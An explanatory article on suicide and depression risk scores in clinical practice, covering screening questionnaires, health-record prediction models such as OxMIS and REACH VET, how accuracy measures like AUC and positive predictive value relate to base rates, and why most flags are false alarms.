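# Suicide and depression risk scores in clinical practice: usefulness, false alarms and misuse

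## What is a suicide or depression risk score, and how is one made?

A suicide risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to attempt or die by suicide within a stated period, such as 90 days or a year. A depression risk score similarly estimates how likely someone is to become or stay depressed. Health services calculate these scores mainly to decide which patients need a fuller assessment or closer follow-up.

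In the United States in 2023, 49,316 people died by suicide, about 1.5 million adults attempted it and 12.8 million adults had serious thoughts of it, according to national figures that Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026) cite in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records*. Roughly thirty people attempted suicide for every one who died, and eight had serious thoughts of it for every one who made an attempt, so a tool that predicts one of these outcomes may predict another poorly. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) cites research across eight US health systems in which more than 83% of those who died by suicide, and more than 92% of those who attempted it, had a health care visit in the preceding 12 months. It is difficult to distinguish these patients from the far larger number who make the same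 kinds of visit but neither attempt suicide nor die by it.

### Three ways of judging risk

The oldest way to assess risk is clinical judgement. A clinician talks with the patient, considers their history and present circumstances, and forms a view without a fixed formula. Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026) write in *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* that routine care of people with severe mental illness still relies largely on clinical judgement. An interview can reveal things that aren't in the patient's records, such as a bereavement last week. However, research cited in *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment* found that judgements vary substantially between clinicians, even experienced ones.

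A risk scale is a questionnaire or checklist with the same questions for everyone, whose points add up to a class such as "high risk" or "low risk". The questionnaire that clinics use most often for this purpose, the PHQ-9, was originally made to measure depression. It has nine questions about the past two weeks, each with four possible answers from "not at all" (0 points) to "nearly every day" (3 points). The total measures how severe a patient's depression is now. It is not strictly a risk score, because it doesn't estimate anything about the future. The ninth item is about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, so a single answer covers a passive wish to be dead, suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) and thoughts of self-injury without any wish to die. *Which PHQ-9 Items Can Effectively Screen for Suicide?* points out that depression questionnaires were never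 designed to evaluate suicide risk.

Clinics still use item 9 for that purpose, but they disagree about which answers are worrying. The Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former military personnel, used item 9 as its first screening question until November 2020. It counted any answer other than "not at all" as positive, according to *VA's implementation of universal screening and evaluation*. The three health systems in the trial by Stumbo and colleagues do a full risk assessment only if the patient answers "more than half the days" or more often.

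The veterans' service replaced item 9 with the screening version of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which was designed to assess suicide risk. It has six yes-or-no items. Five cover the severity of any suicidal ideation, including any intention or plan, and one covers recent and lifetime suicidal behaviour. Patients now answer it every year. According to *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, a patient who reports suicidal behaviour in the past three months, or thoughts in the past month about how to make an attempt, must then have a full evaluation by a licensed clinician.

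Emergency departments use such questionnaires too. In *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022) studied the Columbia screener in a Swedish psychiatric emergency department. They wrote that screening there is routine, although evidence for the instruments is sparse. *Feasibility and importance of universal suicide screening in a pediatric emergency department* reports that a large US children's emergency department screened 17,332 patients aged 10 to 18 with a combination of two tools, and that 83.9% were rated at minimal risk and 7.0% at high risk.

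A questionnaire works only if patients receive it and answer candidly, but some miss or refuse the screening and some conceal what they are thinking. A risk model is a statistical formula or algorithm that calculates a risk score from data already in the patient's record, so a health service can score every patient without asking new questions. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) used such a model to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days for each of 77,973 patients. The Veterans Health Administration uses another in its REACH VET programme.

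In practice the three overlap. In the clinics that Stumbo and colleagues describe, patients usually complete a PHQ-9, then the Columbia scale if item 9 is positive, and the clinician then decides whether to refer them. The sequence can stop if a patient skips item 9 or denies thoughts of death or self-harm. Their trial adds a risk model, and when the model flags a patient, the clinician is meant to use the Columbia scale whatever the patient answered. The clinician still decides on treatment. The trial's protocol also distinguishes "clinical" risk, which the treating clinician perceives, from "statistical" risk, which the model estimates, and a patient may have one without the other.

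### Building a model from health records

A systematic review by Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, found 167 models, only 28 of which were available in a form others could use. Some of the best documented models come from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of US health systems that organise their records in a common format for research. Simon and colleagues (2018) published the definitions, code and coefficients in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, so readers can follow the construction from start to finish.

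They began with seven health systems serving about 8 million members in nine states. They took every outpatient visit from 2009 to mid-2015 in which a member aged 13 or over either went to a specialty mental health clinic or had a mental health diagnosis recorded in primary care. This gave almost 20 million visits by 2.96 million patients. The sample excluded people with no recorded mental health diagnosis or treatment, who by the paper's estimate make up between a third and a half of those who attempt suicide or die by it.

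Each prediction is for a single visit. A patient with thirty visits contributes thirty rows of data, each with its own predictors and outcome, because a person's risk changes over time and a clinician needs to know the risk today. The same suicide attempt can therefore count several times, since a patient in crisis often makes several visits in a few weeks. The records held 24,133 distinct suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit, but nearly 89,000 visits were followed by an attempt within 90 days.

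For each visit, the researchers then drew up a list of predictors from up to five years of earlier records. These covered age, sex, race and ethnicity, type of insurance, neighbourhood income and education, psychiatric and substance use diagnoses, earlier suicide attempts and other injuries, psychiatric medication, emergency and inpatient care, general medical conditions and any PHQ-9 answers on file. The researchers coded nearly all of these as yes-or-no indicators. Each diagnosis had separate indicators for the last 90 days, the last year and the last five years, so a recent diagnosis switched on all three and an old one only the last. Item 9 accounted for 24 indicators, some of which recorded that no answer was on file. Those indicators mattered because only 10% of specialty visits and 5% of primary care visits had an item 9 answer from the same day. With 164 interactions, which are combinations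 of two characteristics such as an item 9 answer and age, the list came to 313 candidate predictors.

The two outcomes were a suicide attempt and a suicide death in the 90 days after the visit. The researchers identified attempts from diagnosis codes in health records and insurance claims, and deaths from state mortality records. They chose 90 days because the help a clinic can offer usually takes weeks or months to deliver. They fitted four models, one for each outcome in each type of clinic. The base rate, meaning the share of visits followed by the outcome, was 0.62% for attempts after specialty visits and 0.26% after primary care visits. For suicide deaths, it was about 0.02% and 0.01%, respectively.

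Fitting means finding the weight that each predictor should carry. The method was logistic regression, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x is 1 if the indicator applies and 0 if it does not, and each b is a coefficient that the computer estimates from the data. The odds are p / (1 − p). A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds, and a coefficient of zero leaves them unchanged. With 313 candidate predictors, an ordinary fit would give some weight to coincidences in the data. The researchers therefore used a variant called the LASSO, which subtracts a penalty proportional to |b₁| + |b₂| + … from the goodness of fit. A predictor gets a coefficient of exactly zero, and so drops out of the model, unless it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. This left 94 predictors for attempts after specialty visits and 29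 for deaths after primary care visits, where there were far fewer events. The researchers then re-estimated the remaining coefficients, because the penalty makes them too small and because visits by the same patient are not independent.

The strongest predictors of an attempt included past diagnoses of depression and of drug or alcohol problems, an earlier attempt, an answer of "nearly every day" to item 9, and a recent psychiatric admission or emergency visit. A predictor with a large coefficient is not necessarily a cause. For example, a recent prescription for a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, also raised the score, but Simon and colleagues regard it as a marker of patients already at higher risk.

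### Testing the model and choosing a threshold

A formula usually looks more accurate on the data used to build it than on new data, so Simon and colleagues fitted their models on a random 65% of the visits and tested them on the other 35%. An invented example helps explain the measures used in such tests, which often come up in debates about risk scores. Suppose a model scores 10,000 patients, of whom 100 will attempt suicide within 90 days, and the clinic flags the 500 with the highest scores.

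| | Attempt within 90 days | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,440 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flagged (40 of 100, or 40%). Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it did not flag (9,440 of 9,900, or about 95%). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome (40 of 500, or 8%). The other 460 flags are false alarms. These figures all depend on the threshold, the score above which the clinic flags a patient. If the clinic lowers the threshold and flags 1,000 people instead of 500, sensitivity will rise or stay the same, while the PPV will normally fall.

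The AUC (area under the curve, called the C-statistic or C-index in some papers) does not depend on any threshold. Pairing each of the 100 people who will make an attempt with each of the 9,900 who will not gives 990,000 pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the person who will make an attempt has the higher score. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rate at which attempts occur. If the model gave the 500 flagged patients an average risk of 8%, it was well calibrated for that group, since 40 of them made an attempt. If it gave them an average of 16%, it overstated their risk twofold. Doubling every score would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, so a model can have a high AUC and still produce the wrong risk for a patient.

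On the visits held back for testing, the Mental Health Research Network models had an AUC of 0.851 for suicide attempts and 0.861 for suicide deaths after specialty visits. After primary care visits, the AUC was 0.853 for attempts and 0.833 for deaths. Predicted risks were close to observed rates. In the 0.5% of specialty visits with the highest predicted risk, the predicted risk of an attempt was 13.0% and the observed rate was 12.7%.

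This test split visits at random, so the same patient could have some visits in the fitting data and others in the test data. That overlap may make a model look more accurate than it is. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, later assessed the same regression model on a larger set of records, keeping all of each person's visits on one side of the split. The AUC for attempts after specialty visits was 0.848, which suggests that the overlap had made little difference to the ranking. However, the model overestimated risk for the 1% of specialty visits with the highest scores, predicting a 14.9% risk of an attempt when the observed rate was 10.4%.

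Shortreed and colleagues also tested whether more elaborate methods would do better than the older model. They tried random forests (collections of decision trees), neural networks and blends of several methods, all with some 1,500 predictors that described the timing and frequency of events in detail. The best blend reached 0.858, compared with 0.848 for the older model. For most health systems, that gain would hardly justify the extra programming and computing, and a regression with about 100 predictors is easier for clinicians to inspect.

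The last step is choosing a threshold. Simon and colleagues report several options for predicting suicide attempts after specialty visits. Flagging the top 1% of visits gives a sensitivity of 16.8% and a PPV of 10.4%. Flagging the top 5% gives 43.7% and 5.4%, and flagging the top 25% gives 79.2% and 2.0%. No threshold is correct on statistical grounds alone, so the choice depends on what a clinic will do after a flag and how many flags its staff can handle.

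The paper based its proposed thresholds on existing practice. The health systems already recommended a structured risk assessment after an item 9 answer of "more than half the days" or "nearly every day", answers that imply a 2% to 3% risk of an attempt within 90 days. The paper suggests a similar assessment when the model's estimate exceeds 5%, and a personal safety plan when it exceeds 10%. It equates these thresholds with the top 5% and top 1% of specialty visits, but an estimate above 5% is only loosely equivalent to the top 5% of visits. The average predicted risk across that whole group was 5.4%, but the highest scores raise the average. Visits between the 95th and 99th percentiles, which make up four-fifths of the group, had an average predicted risk of 4.1%. A clinic that flags every estimate above 5% would therefore flag noticeably fewer visits than one that flags the top 5%.

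### A calculator for severe mental illness

OxMIS, the Oxford Mental Illness and Suicide tool, requires only a web page and 17 answers, whereas the Mental Health Research Network models require a data warehouse. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness*, used Swedish national registers to build it for people aged 15 to 65 with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders or bipolar disorder. It estimates the risk of death by suicide within 12 months, but not the risk of suicide attempts. The data included one randomly chosen episode of care per patient. The American team used the LASSO to select from hundreds of candidate variables, but Fazel and colleagues ranked 24 variables in advance by the strength of earlier evidence and kept the strongest group regardless of what the new data showed.

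The result is again a logistic regression, small enough to work through by hand. Being an inpatient at the time of assessment multiplies the odds of suicide by 2.95, and previous self-harm multiplies them by 2.55. A patient with both factors has about 7.5 times the odds of an otherwise identical patient with neither.

Fazel and colleagues tested OxMIS on 16,387 patients from regions of Sweden whose data had not been used to fit the model. The AUC was 0.71. With a threshold of 1% risk, the model flagged 4,182 patients, of whom 77 died by suicide within the year. Of the 12,205 it did not flag, 62 died by suicide. Sensitivity was 55% and the PPV was 2%. Because of those two figures, they dropped the labels "high risk" and "low risk". Their calculator shows only a probability, or a range of probabilities when some answers are missing, and they recommend using it alongside an assessment of the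 patient's needs.

Risk calculators become outdated as diagnoses, treatments and suicide rates change. *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* (Sariaslan, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2023) tested OxMIS outside Sweden, and in November 2026 Yu and colleagues published a successor with a separate model for each diagnosis. The schizophrenia-spectrum model has 11 predictors and reached an AUC of 0.68 in Finnish data; the bipolar model has 9 and reached 0.77. Both models tended to overstate risk when the estimate was above about 3%, as it was for fewer than 2% of patients. The researchers recommend capping the estimate at 5%, so a clinician who sees "5%" on such a calculator should read it as the top of the scale.

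### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these tests treat the recorded outcome as true. A suicide attempt is usually recorded as a diagnosis code, which appears only if the patient sought care, the clinician recognised self-harm, and someone entered it as such. Self-harm here means intentional self-injury or self-poisoning for any reason, and a suicide attempt is self-harm with some intent to die. Diagnosis codes do not separate the two, which is why Simon and colleagues write of "probable" suicide attempts.

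Kumar and colleagues estimated how many patients with a history of self-harm have no code for it, using the records of 1,329,120 US veterans, a random quarter of those with at least two years of records between 1999 and 2019. Only 24,625 of them, or 1.85%, had any code for self-harm. An ordinary model would assume that everyone else had never self-harmed. The researchers instead used positive and unlabelled learning, a machine-learning method that treats the coded cases as known and all other patients as an unknown mixture. Their version sorts the coded cases into subtypes, estimates how common each subtype is among the uncoded patients, and gives each uncoded patient a probability of having self-harmed. It allows for the likelihood that clinicians code some kinds of self-harm more readily than others. The researchers' first estimate was that 8.77% of the uncoded veterans had a history of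 self-harm.

To check the estimate, four reviewers, with a psychiatrist, searched the clinical notes of 97 veterans without a self-harm code, one from each percentage point of estimated probability from 1% to 97%. They found self-harm documented for 39, fewer than the roughly 48 implied by the model's probabilities. After scaling the probabilities down to match, Kumar and colleagues estimated that 6.18% of uncoded veterans had self-harm documented in their notes, and that the codes captured 23.4% of all documented histories (95% confidence interval 17.8% to 31.5%).

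So about three histories in four were missing from the codes. The exact figure is uncertain because it rests on one correction, derived from 97 charts and applied to 1.3 million people. Since the charts were spread evenly over the probability range, only a handful came from the low probabilities where most veterans must lie. The model agreed only moderately with the reviewers (AUC 0.68), and the reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other. In 11 of the 39 positive charts at least one of them had missed the evidence, and they debated whether punching a wall in anger counts. Still, even at the upper end of the interval, more than two-thirds of documented histories were uncoded.

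The 23.4% should not be applied to the Mental Health Research Network's 90-day outcomes. Kumar and colleagues counted self-harm at any time, with or without intent to die, and some of the events the codes missed were attempts made before the veteran enrolled. The veterans' service is funded per enrolled patient, so it has less reason to code exhaustively than a hospital that bills for each service. It also records suicidal behaviour in separate note templates. Simon and colleagues, by contrast, chose health systems with high and consistent use of injury codes. The veterans' figures are more relevant to the predictors, because earlier self-harm is among the strongest of them and a missing history lowers a patient's score.

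One cause of the gap, present everywhere, is that coding rules require a statement of intent for every injury or poisoning, and coders often record an accident when the notes are unclear. Researchers can recover some of the missed attempts by also counting injuries of "undetermined" intent. When Simon and colleagues did this, they found about 25% more attempts.

Including more codes also mislabels some events as self-harm. In the same health systems, earlier checks of the records found that fewer than 20% of these codes did not reflect real self-harm. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*, a study of five other US health systems, accepted codes for suicide attempts if expert review of the records confirmed more than 70% of them, so nearly 30% could be wrong.

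Suicide deaths are more certain, but medical examiners may miss up to a quarter of them, according to research cited by Simon and colleagues. To compensate, both Simon's and Fazel's teams followed the usual practice of counting deaths of undetermined intent as suicides, which added 5% to 10% to the count in the American data.

Random errors of this kind blur the difference between the two groups and make a model seem less accurate than it is, while errors that tend to agree with the model's score make it seem more accurate. For example, a clinician who treats an injured patient with a long psychiatric history may well suspect self-harm and code it, but may record the same injury as an accident in a patient with no such history. If the second patient had in fact attempted suicide, the test would still count that patient's low score as a correct prediction.

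## How accurate are the predictions, and why are most flags false alarms?

Most flags would still be false alarms even if health records captured every suicide attempt and death. The models rank patients fairly well, but so few patients attempt suicide or die by it in a given month or year that wrongly flagging even a small share of the others produces far more false flags than true ones.

### From base rate to positive predictive value

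The PPV depends on the base rate and on the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a tool flags people who will have the outcome than people who will not:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

In the invented example of 10,000 patients, the model flagged 40% of the people who would attempt suicide and 4.65% of those who would not, so the likelihood ratio was 8.6.

Bayes' rule combines the two quantities. Call the base rate b. A share b × sensitivity of the population will have the outcome and get a flag. A share (1 − b) × (1 − specificity) will not have the outcome and will get a flag anyway. The PPV is the first share divided by the sum of both:

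PPV = b × sensitivity / [b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)]

Dividing the first share by the second gives a simpler form, in odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = b / (1 − b) × LR+

A flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by the likelihood ratio. In the example, the odds before the flag were 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 8.6 gives odds of 0.087. That is a probability of 0.087 / 1.087, or 8%, which matches the PPV found by counting people.

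Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, applied this rule to several groups of patients. The table shows four of those groups and uses a likelihood ratio of 10, which is close to the ratio they found for models that predict suicide.

| Outcome within one year | Base rate | PPV | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
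| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Suicide, after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20 |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 5 |
| Repeat self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 0.5 |

The model is equally good in all four rows, and only the base rate changes. When the outcome is rare, the PPV is roughly the base rate times the likelihood ratio, so a flag that raises a very small risk tenfold still leaves it small. For half of all flags to be correct, the likelihood ratio would have to be (1 − b) / b, where b is the base rate. That is 49 at a base rate of 2% and 9,999 at 0.01%.

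In the bottom row, two flags in three would be correct, but that row covers repeat self-harm, with or without intent to die, over a whole year. Spittal and colleagues argue that predictions are most useful in the days and weeks after discharge. The base rate is lower over these shorter periods. Of patients who leave a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% are back in hospital for self-harm within a year, but only 2.1% within four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, the PPV would fall from 58% over a year to 30% over four weeks.

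### Why a high AUC does not prevent false alarms

Each pair used to calculate the AUC contains one person with the outcome and one without, so the AUC does not depend on how common the outcome is among patients.

The Mental Health Research Network models had a high AUC but a low PPV. After specialty visits, the AUC was above 0.85 for both suicide attempts and suicide deaths. Flagging the 5% of visits with the highest risk scores gave a PPV of 5.4% for attempts. For deaths, Spittal and colleagues calculate a likelihood ratio of 11.0 and a PPV of 0.3% at a similar threshold, which means about 997 of every 1,000 flags were false alarms. The model for deaths ranked visits slightly better than the model for attempts, but its PPV was lower because roughly thirty times as many visits were followed by an attempt as by a death.

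Even a much better model would produce mostly false alarms for an outcome as rare as suicide. If the scores of people with and without the outcome follow bell curves of equal width, and the clinic sets the threshold for 95% specificity, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 43% and a likelihood ratio of 8.6. An AUC of 0.95, higher than almost anything in this field, corresponds to a sensitivity of 75% and a likelihood ratio of 15. For suicide in the year after psychiatric discharge (base rate 0.5%), that improvement would raise the PPV from about 4% to 7%. The clinic would identify many more of the people who will die by suicide, but it would still flag 5% of everyone else. Even with 100% sensitivity, the likelihood ratio at that specificity would be only 20 and the PPV 9%.

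To reduce false alarms substantially, a clinic has to flag fewer people, so it misses more of those who will have the outcome. When the Mental Health Research Network team raised the threshold from the top 5% to the top 1% of specialty visits, the PPV for attempts nearly doubled, but sensitivity fell by more than half.

### Two reviews, two verdicts

In 2019, Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 models in *Prediction models for suicide attempts and deaths* and concluded that the models classified people accurately overall, but that "their accuracy of predicting a future suicide event is near zero" (quoted in Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021). *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, the 2021 paper by Corke and colleagues, pooled 102 models of suicide death covering 20 million people. The AUC was 0.79. The models flagged 44% of the people who died by suicide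 (the sensitivity), and in cohort studies 2.8% of the people flagged died by suicide (the PPV). These figures are probably optimistic, because the review used each model's performance on the data used to build it. Machine-learning models seemed to separate high-risk from lower-risk patients better than clinical judgement did (odds ratios of 11.6 and 4.7), but the difference could have been due to chance.

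Two larger reviews appeared within a month of each other in autumn 2025. Spittal and colleagues judged machine-learning models too inaccurate for screening patients or deciding who gets treatment. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found five models with good predictive performance and wrote that blanket criticism of such models is not based on evidence.

Spittal and colleagues searched for studies up to April 2025 that used machine learning to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. They left out suicidal ideation and self-reported attempts. They also needed the number of correct and incorrect classifications from each study, and dropped 48 studies that did not provide enough information. This left 53 studies with 35 million records. When a study reported several thresholds, they used the one that flagged the top 5%. They then pooled the results by outcome and study design:

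| Outcome and design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

A cohort study follows a group of patients and counts how many have the outcome, while a case-control study starts with people who have had it and picks others for comparison. Researchers in a case-control study therefore set the base rate, often near half, which can make the PPV look very high. One of the 53 studies, by Cansel and colleagues (2023), compared people treated in a Turkish emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy volunteers. Of the 218 participants, 45% had attempted suicide, and the PPV was 83.5%. With the same likelihood ratio, the PPV would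 be about 12% at the 2.1% base rate that Spittal and colleagues use for self-harm. The PPVs in the table already include this correction.

The 6% PPV for suicide does not apply to an ordinary clinic, because it depends on a base rate of 0.7%. Some of the cohorts behind that figure were at very high risk. In an Iranian group who had already attempted suicide, 8.4% died by suicide during follow-up. In the outpatient data from the Mental Health Research Network, the base rate over 90 days was about 0.02%, so the PPV was only 0.3%. PPV can be much higher where the outcome is more common. Chen and colleagues (2020) studied Swedish psychiatric patients aged 18 to 39, of whom 3.7% attempted or died by suicide within 90 days. With a likelihood ratio of 14, their model had a PPV of 35%, among the highest in the large cohorts.

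There are other reasons to treat the pooled figures as approximate. Several studies drew on the same health systems, and the reviewers could not adjust for the overlap. The analysis includes one of these studies, by Coley and colleagues (2023), with a likelihood ratio of 853 for suicide within 90 days, whereas closely related models built on similar records had ratios of 11 and 13. The figure of 853 is hardly credible and can only have raised the average. The reviewers rated only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias.

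Spittal and colleagues also stress that the models label more than half of the people who later self-harm or die by suicide as low risk. That is true at the threshold they chose. A clinic that flagged the top 25% would miss far fewer, at the price of many more false alarms. Still, the absence of a flag is weak reassurance at the usual threshold. For self-harm, the pooled results imply that an unflagged patient's risk is about 1.3%, compared with 2.1% for patients in general. (The review itself reports that 96% of unflagged patients do not go on to self-harm. This must be a mistake, since nearly 98% of all patients in that calculation do not.)

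The review by Seyedsalehi and colleagues was broader in one respect, because it included any model with statistically derived weights, whether or not its developers called it machine learning. It excluded checklists and clinical judgement. The main search ended in November 2021, and an update in October 2024 looked for new tests of the models already found. Researchers had externally validated only 14 of the 167 models, meaning they had tested them on data from outside the original study. The median AUC was 0.82 when reported by the developers and 0.81 in external validation, which the reviewers consider comparable to models in heart and lung disease. This is evidence against the claim that suicide risk cannot be predicted at all. But the AUC can't be used on its own to work out how many flags will be false, because it doesn't account for how common the outcome is.

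The review rated every development study and 27 of the 29 external validations at high risk of bias. The most common fault, in 92% of cases, was a missing or flawed assessment of performance, usually because researchers had not checked calibration properly. In 77%, too few people had the outcome, and in 66%, researchers had handled missing data badly or not explained how they handled it.

Some of the models could not work in a clinic. Su and colleagues, for instance, chose which records their model could use by counting back from each patient's first suicide attempt, a date that a clinician assessing a patient's future risk doesn't have. For a quarter of the models, developers rebalanced the data because attempts are rare, for example by discarding most of the patients without an attempt. A model trained on a sample in which half the people attempted suicide will give risk estimates that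 fit that sample but are far too high for real patients. Rebalancing may not change how the model ranks patients, so the error may not show up in the AUC. Developers can correct the estimates afterwards, but did so for only one of these 41 models.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues judged that five models, OxMIS and four from the Mental Health Research Network, ranked patients well and gave roughly correct probabilities in new data. Only the two OxMIS validations were at low risk of bias. The network's two models for suicide death overestimated risk two- to fourfold in the 0.5% of visits with the highest scores. Seyedsalehi and colleagues report this but still count the models as adequately calibrated, which seems generous because clinics are most likely to act on those visits.

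OxMIS shows how both reviews can be right about the numbers. Spittal and colleagues did not include it because it is an ordinary regression. In its Swedish test, at the 1% threshold, it flagged just over half of the patients who died by suicide, but also a quarter of those who did not. That is a likelihood ratio of 2.2, well below the 10 that Spittal and colleagues cite as the minimum for clinical usefulness. It is still among the best models available by the standards of Seyedsalehi and colleagues, because about 2 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 2% die by suicide. The other 98 become false alarms only when a clinic turns the estimate into a yes or no.

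Seena Fazel and Thomas Fanshawe, two of the authors who judged OxMIS a success, had helped to build it. Greg Carter, the last author of the more critical review, was also first author of an Australian and New Zealand guideline that advises against using risk categories to allocate treatment. These earlier commitments matter mainly for how the two teams chose their standards, since readers can check the figures in either case.

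On those standards, neither review settles how high a PPV needs to be. A simple rule shows what the answer depends on. Let B be the benefit of acting on a flag when the patient would otherwise have had the outcome, allowing for the fact that help often fails, and let C be the cost of acting when the patient would not. Acting is worthwhile on average if

PPV > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of a correct flag is 19 times the harm of a false alarm, a PPV of 5% is enough. The only scenarios Spittal and colleagues describe as clinically useful have PPVs of about 78% or more, so even the 66% for repeat self-harm is too low. Under the rule above, a threshold of 78% implies that the harm of a false alarm is over three times the benefit of a correct flag. That may be defensible for compulsory admission to hospital, but it would be strange for a phone call.

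Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation which found that a programme of active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the tool that selected patients had a sensitivity of at least 17% at 95% specificity. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the minimum sensitivity was 36%. The pooled models exceed both thresholds. The reviewers object that such a scheme would still leave out more than half of the people who go on to self-harm or die by suicide, many of whom could have benefited from the same help. This objection is serious if patients must be flagged to receive care, but weaker if a flag only adds an offer of help to the care everyone already receives.

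Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that only two studies, covering seven of the 167 models, had weighed the benefit of correct flags against the harm of false ones. Both used the results to choose a threshold, but they should have decided beforehand which thresholds made clinical sense.

### The veterans' service: 6,276 flags and 3.4 deaths

The largest programme in routine use is the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET. Every month, its model estimates each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days, and the agency flags the 0.1% with the highest estimates. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018 and compared them with the deaths and attempts that followed. The table gives monthly averages.

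| | Suicide deaths | Suicide attempts and deaths combined |
|---|---|---|
| Among all 6,277,109 patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Among the 6,276 flagged patients | 3.4 | 324.8 |
| PPV | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Share of events outside the flagged group | 98.1% | 85.5% |
| Highest PPV possible with this group size | 2.85% | 35.6% |

For suicide deaths, about one flag in 1,850 was correct. This was much better than chance, because 6,276 patients picked at random would have included an average of 0.18 suicide deaths a month. The flagged veterans died by suicide at 19 times the rate of the others, and the likelihood ratio was also about 19, nearly twice that of the typical model in the review by Spittal and colleagues. Most flags were still false alarms because suicide was rare. The base rate was 2.85 per 100,000 in a month, and 19 times that is 54 per 100,000, or 0.054%.

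The bottom row of the table follows from the size of the group. Even if a perfect model had flagged all 179 veterans who died, the other 6,097 of its 6,276 flags would have been false alarms, so the PPV could not have exceeded 2.85%. No model could reach a PPV of 20% in this programme without flagging a much smaller group. But group size doesn't explain why the actual PPV was only about a fiftieth of the 2.85% maximum. The model flagged fewer than 2% of the veterans who died, although the group was large enough to include them all.

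The PPV also looks small because it covers only 30 days. If the flagged group's monthly rate continued for a year, it would be about 650 suicide deaths per 100,000, compared with 34 among all the service's patients. That rate is very high, although more than 99 in 100 flagged patients would not die by suicide that year. The estimate is rough because it is based on only about 17 deaths among flagged patients over five months, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio is 12 to 31.

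The results for attempts and deaths combined are much better. About one flagged patient in 19 attempted suicide or died by it within the month. Part of the improvement comes from the base rate, which was about 12 times higher. But the PPV rose almost a hundredfold, so the model must also separate the two groups better on this outcome, even though its developers built it to predict deaths. Harris and colleagues do not explain why. One likely reason is that past attempts, which were among the original model's inputs, predict further attempts better than they predict deaths. Another may be that the service relies on diagnosis codes and staff reports to record attempts, and its staff are more likely to learn of an attempt by a patient they already see often and worry about. If so, some of the apparent accuracy comes from better recording among flagged patients.

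Clinicians were already contacting flagged veterans in 2018, so the flag for any veteran whose death they prevented would count as a false alarm in these figures. Harris and colleagues think this effect was minimal, because an evaluation of the programme had found no reduction in suicide deaths and only a small one in recorded attempts. The service is revising the model, which still used coefficients from 2017.

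### Would better data or more complex models help?

More elaborate analysis of the same kind of records has so far still produced mostly false alarms. Yang and colleagues (2025), whose study is among the 53 that Spittal and colleagues pooled, applied a neural network called TransformEHR to the records of veterans who had been psychiatric inpatients. For suicide within 180 days, the likelihood ratio was 12.3 and the PPV was 1.6%.

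A very short questionnaire may predict suicidal ideation almost as well as a complex model. *Predictive Modeling of Suicidal Ideation in US Veterans* (2026) used a national survey that questioned the same veterans twice, about a year apart. The simplest model used only the total score on the PHQ-2, the first two questions of the PHQ-9, which cover low mood and loss of interest. Its AUC for suicidal ideation in the past year was 0.80. Five methods, from logistic regression to a neural network, reached 0.78 to 0.83 using nine predictors that a clinic would normally have, so some did worse than the PHQ-2 alone. With 32 predictors, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.88.

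The paper calls the overall gain clinically modest, which is clearly right for the nine-predictor models but more debatable for the larger set. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, going from 0.80 to 0.88 would raise sensitivity from about a third to a half at 95% specificity. But a clinic would need to collect 32 pieces of information about each patient, many of which it does not routinely have. The result also applies only to thoughts of suicide, which are far more common than attempts or deaths. Two questions about mood might be much worse at identifying the small minority who go on to attempt suicide.

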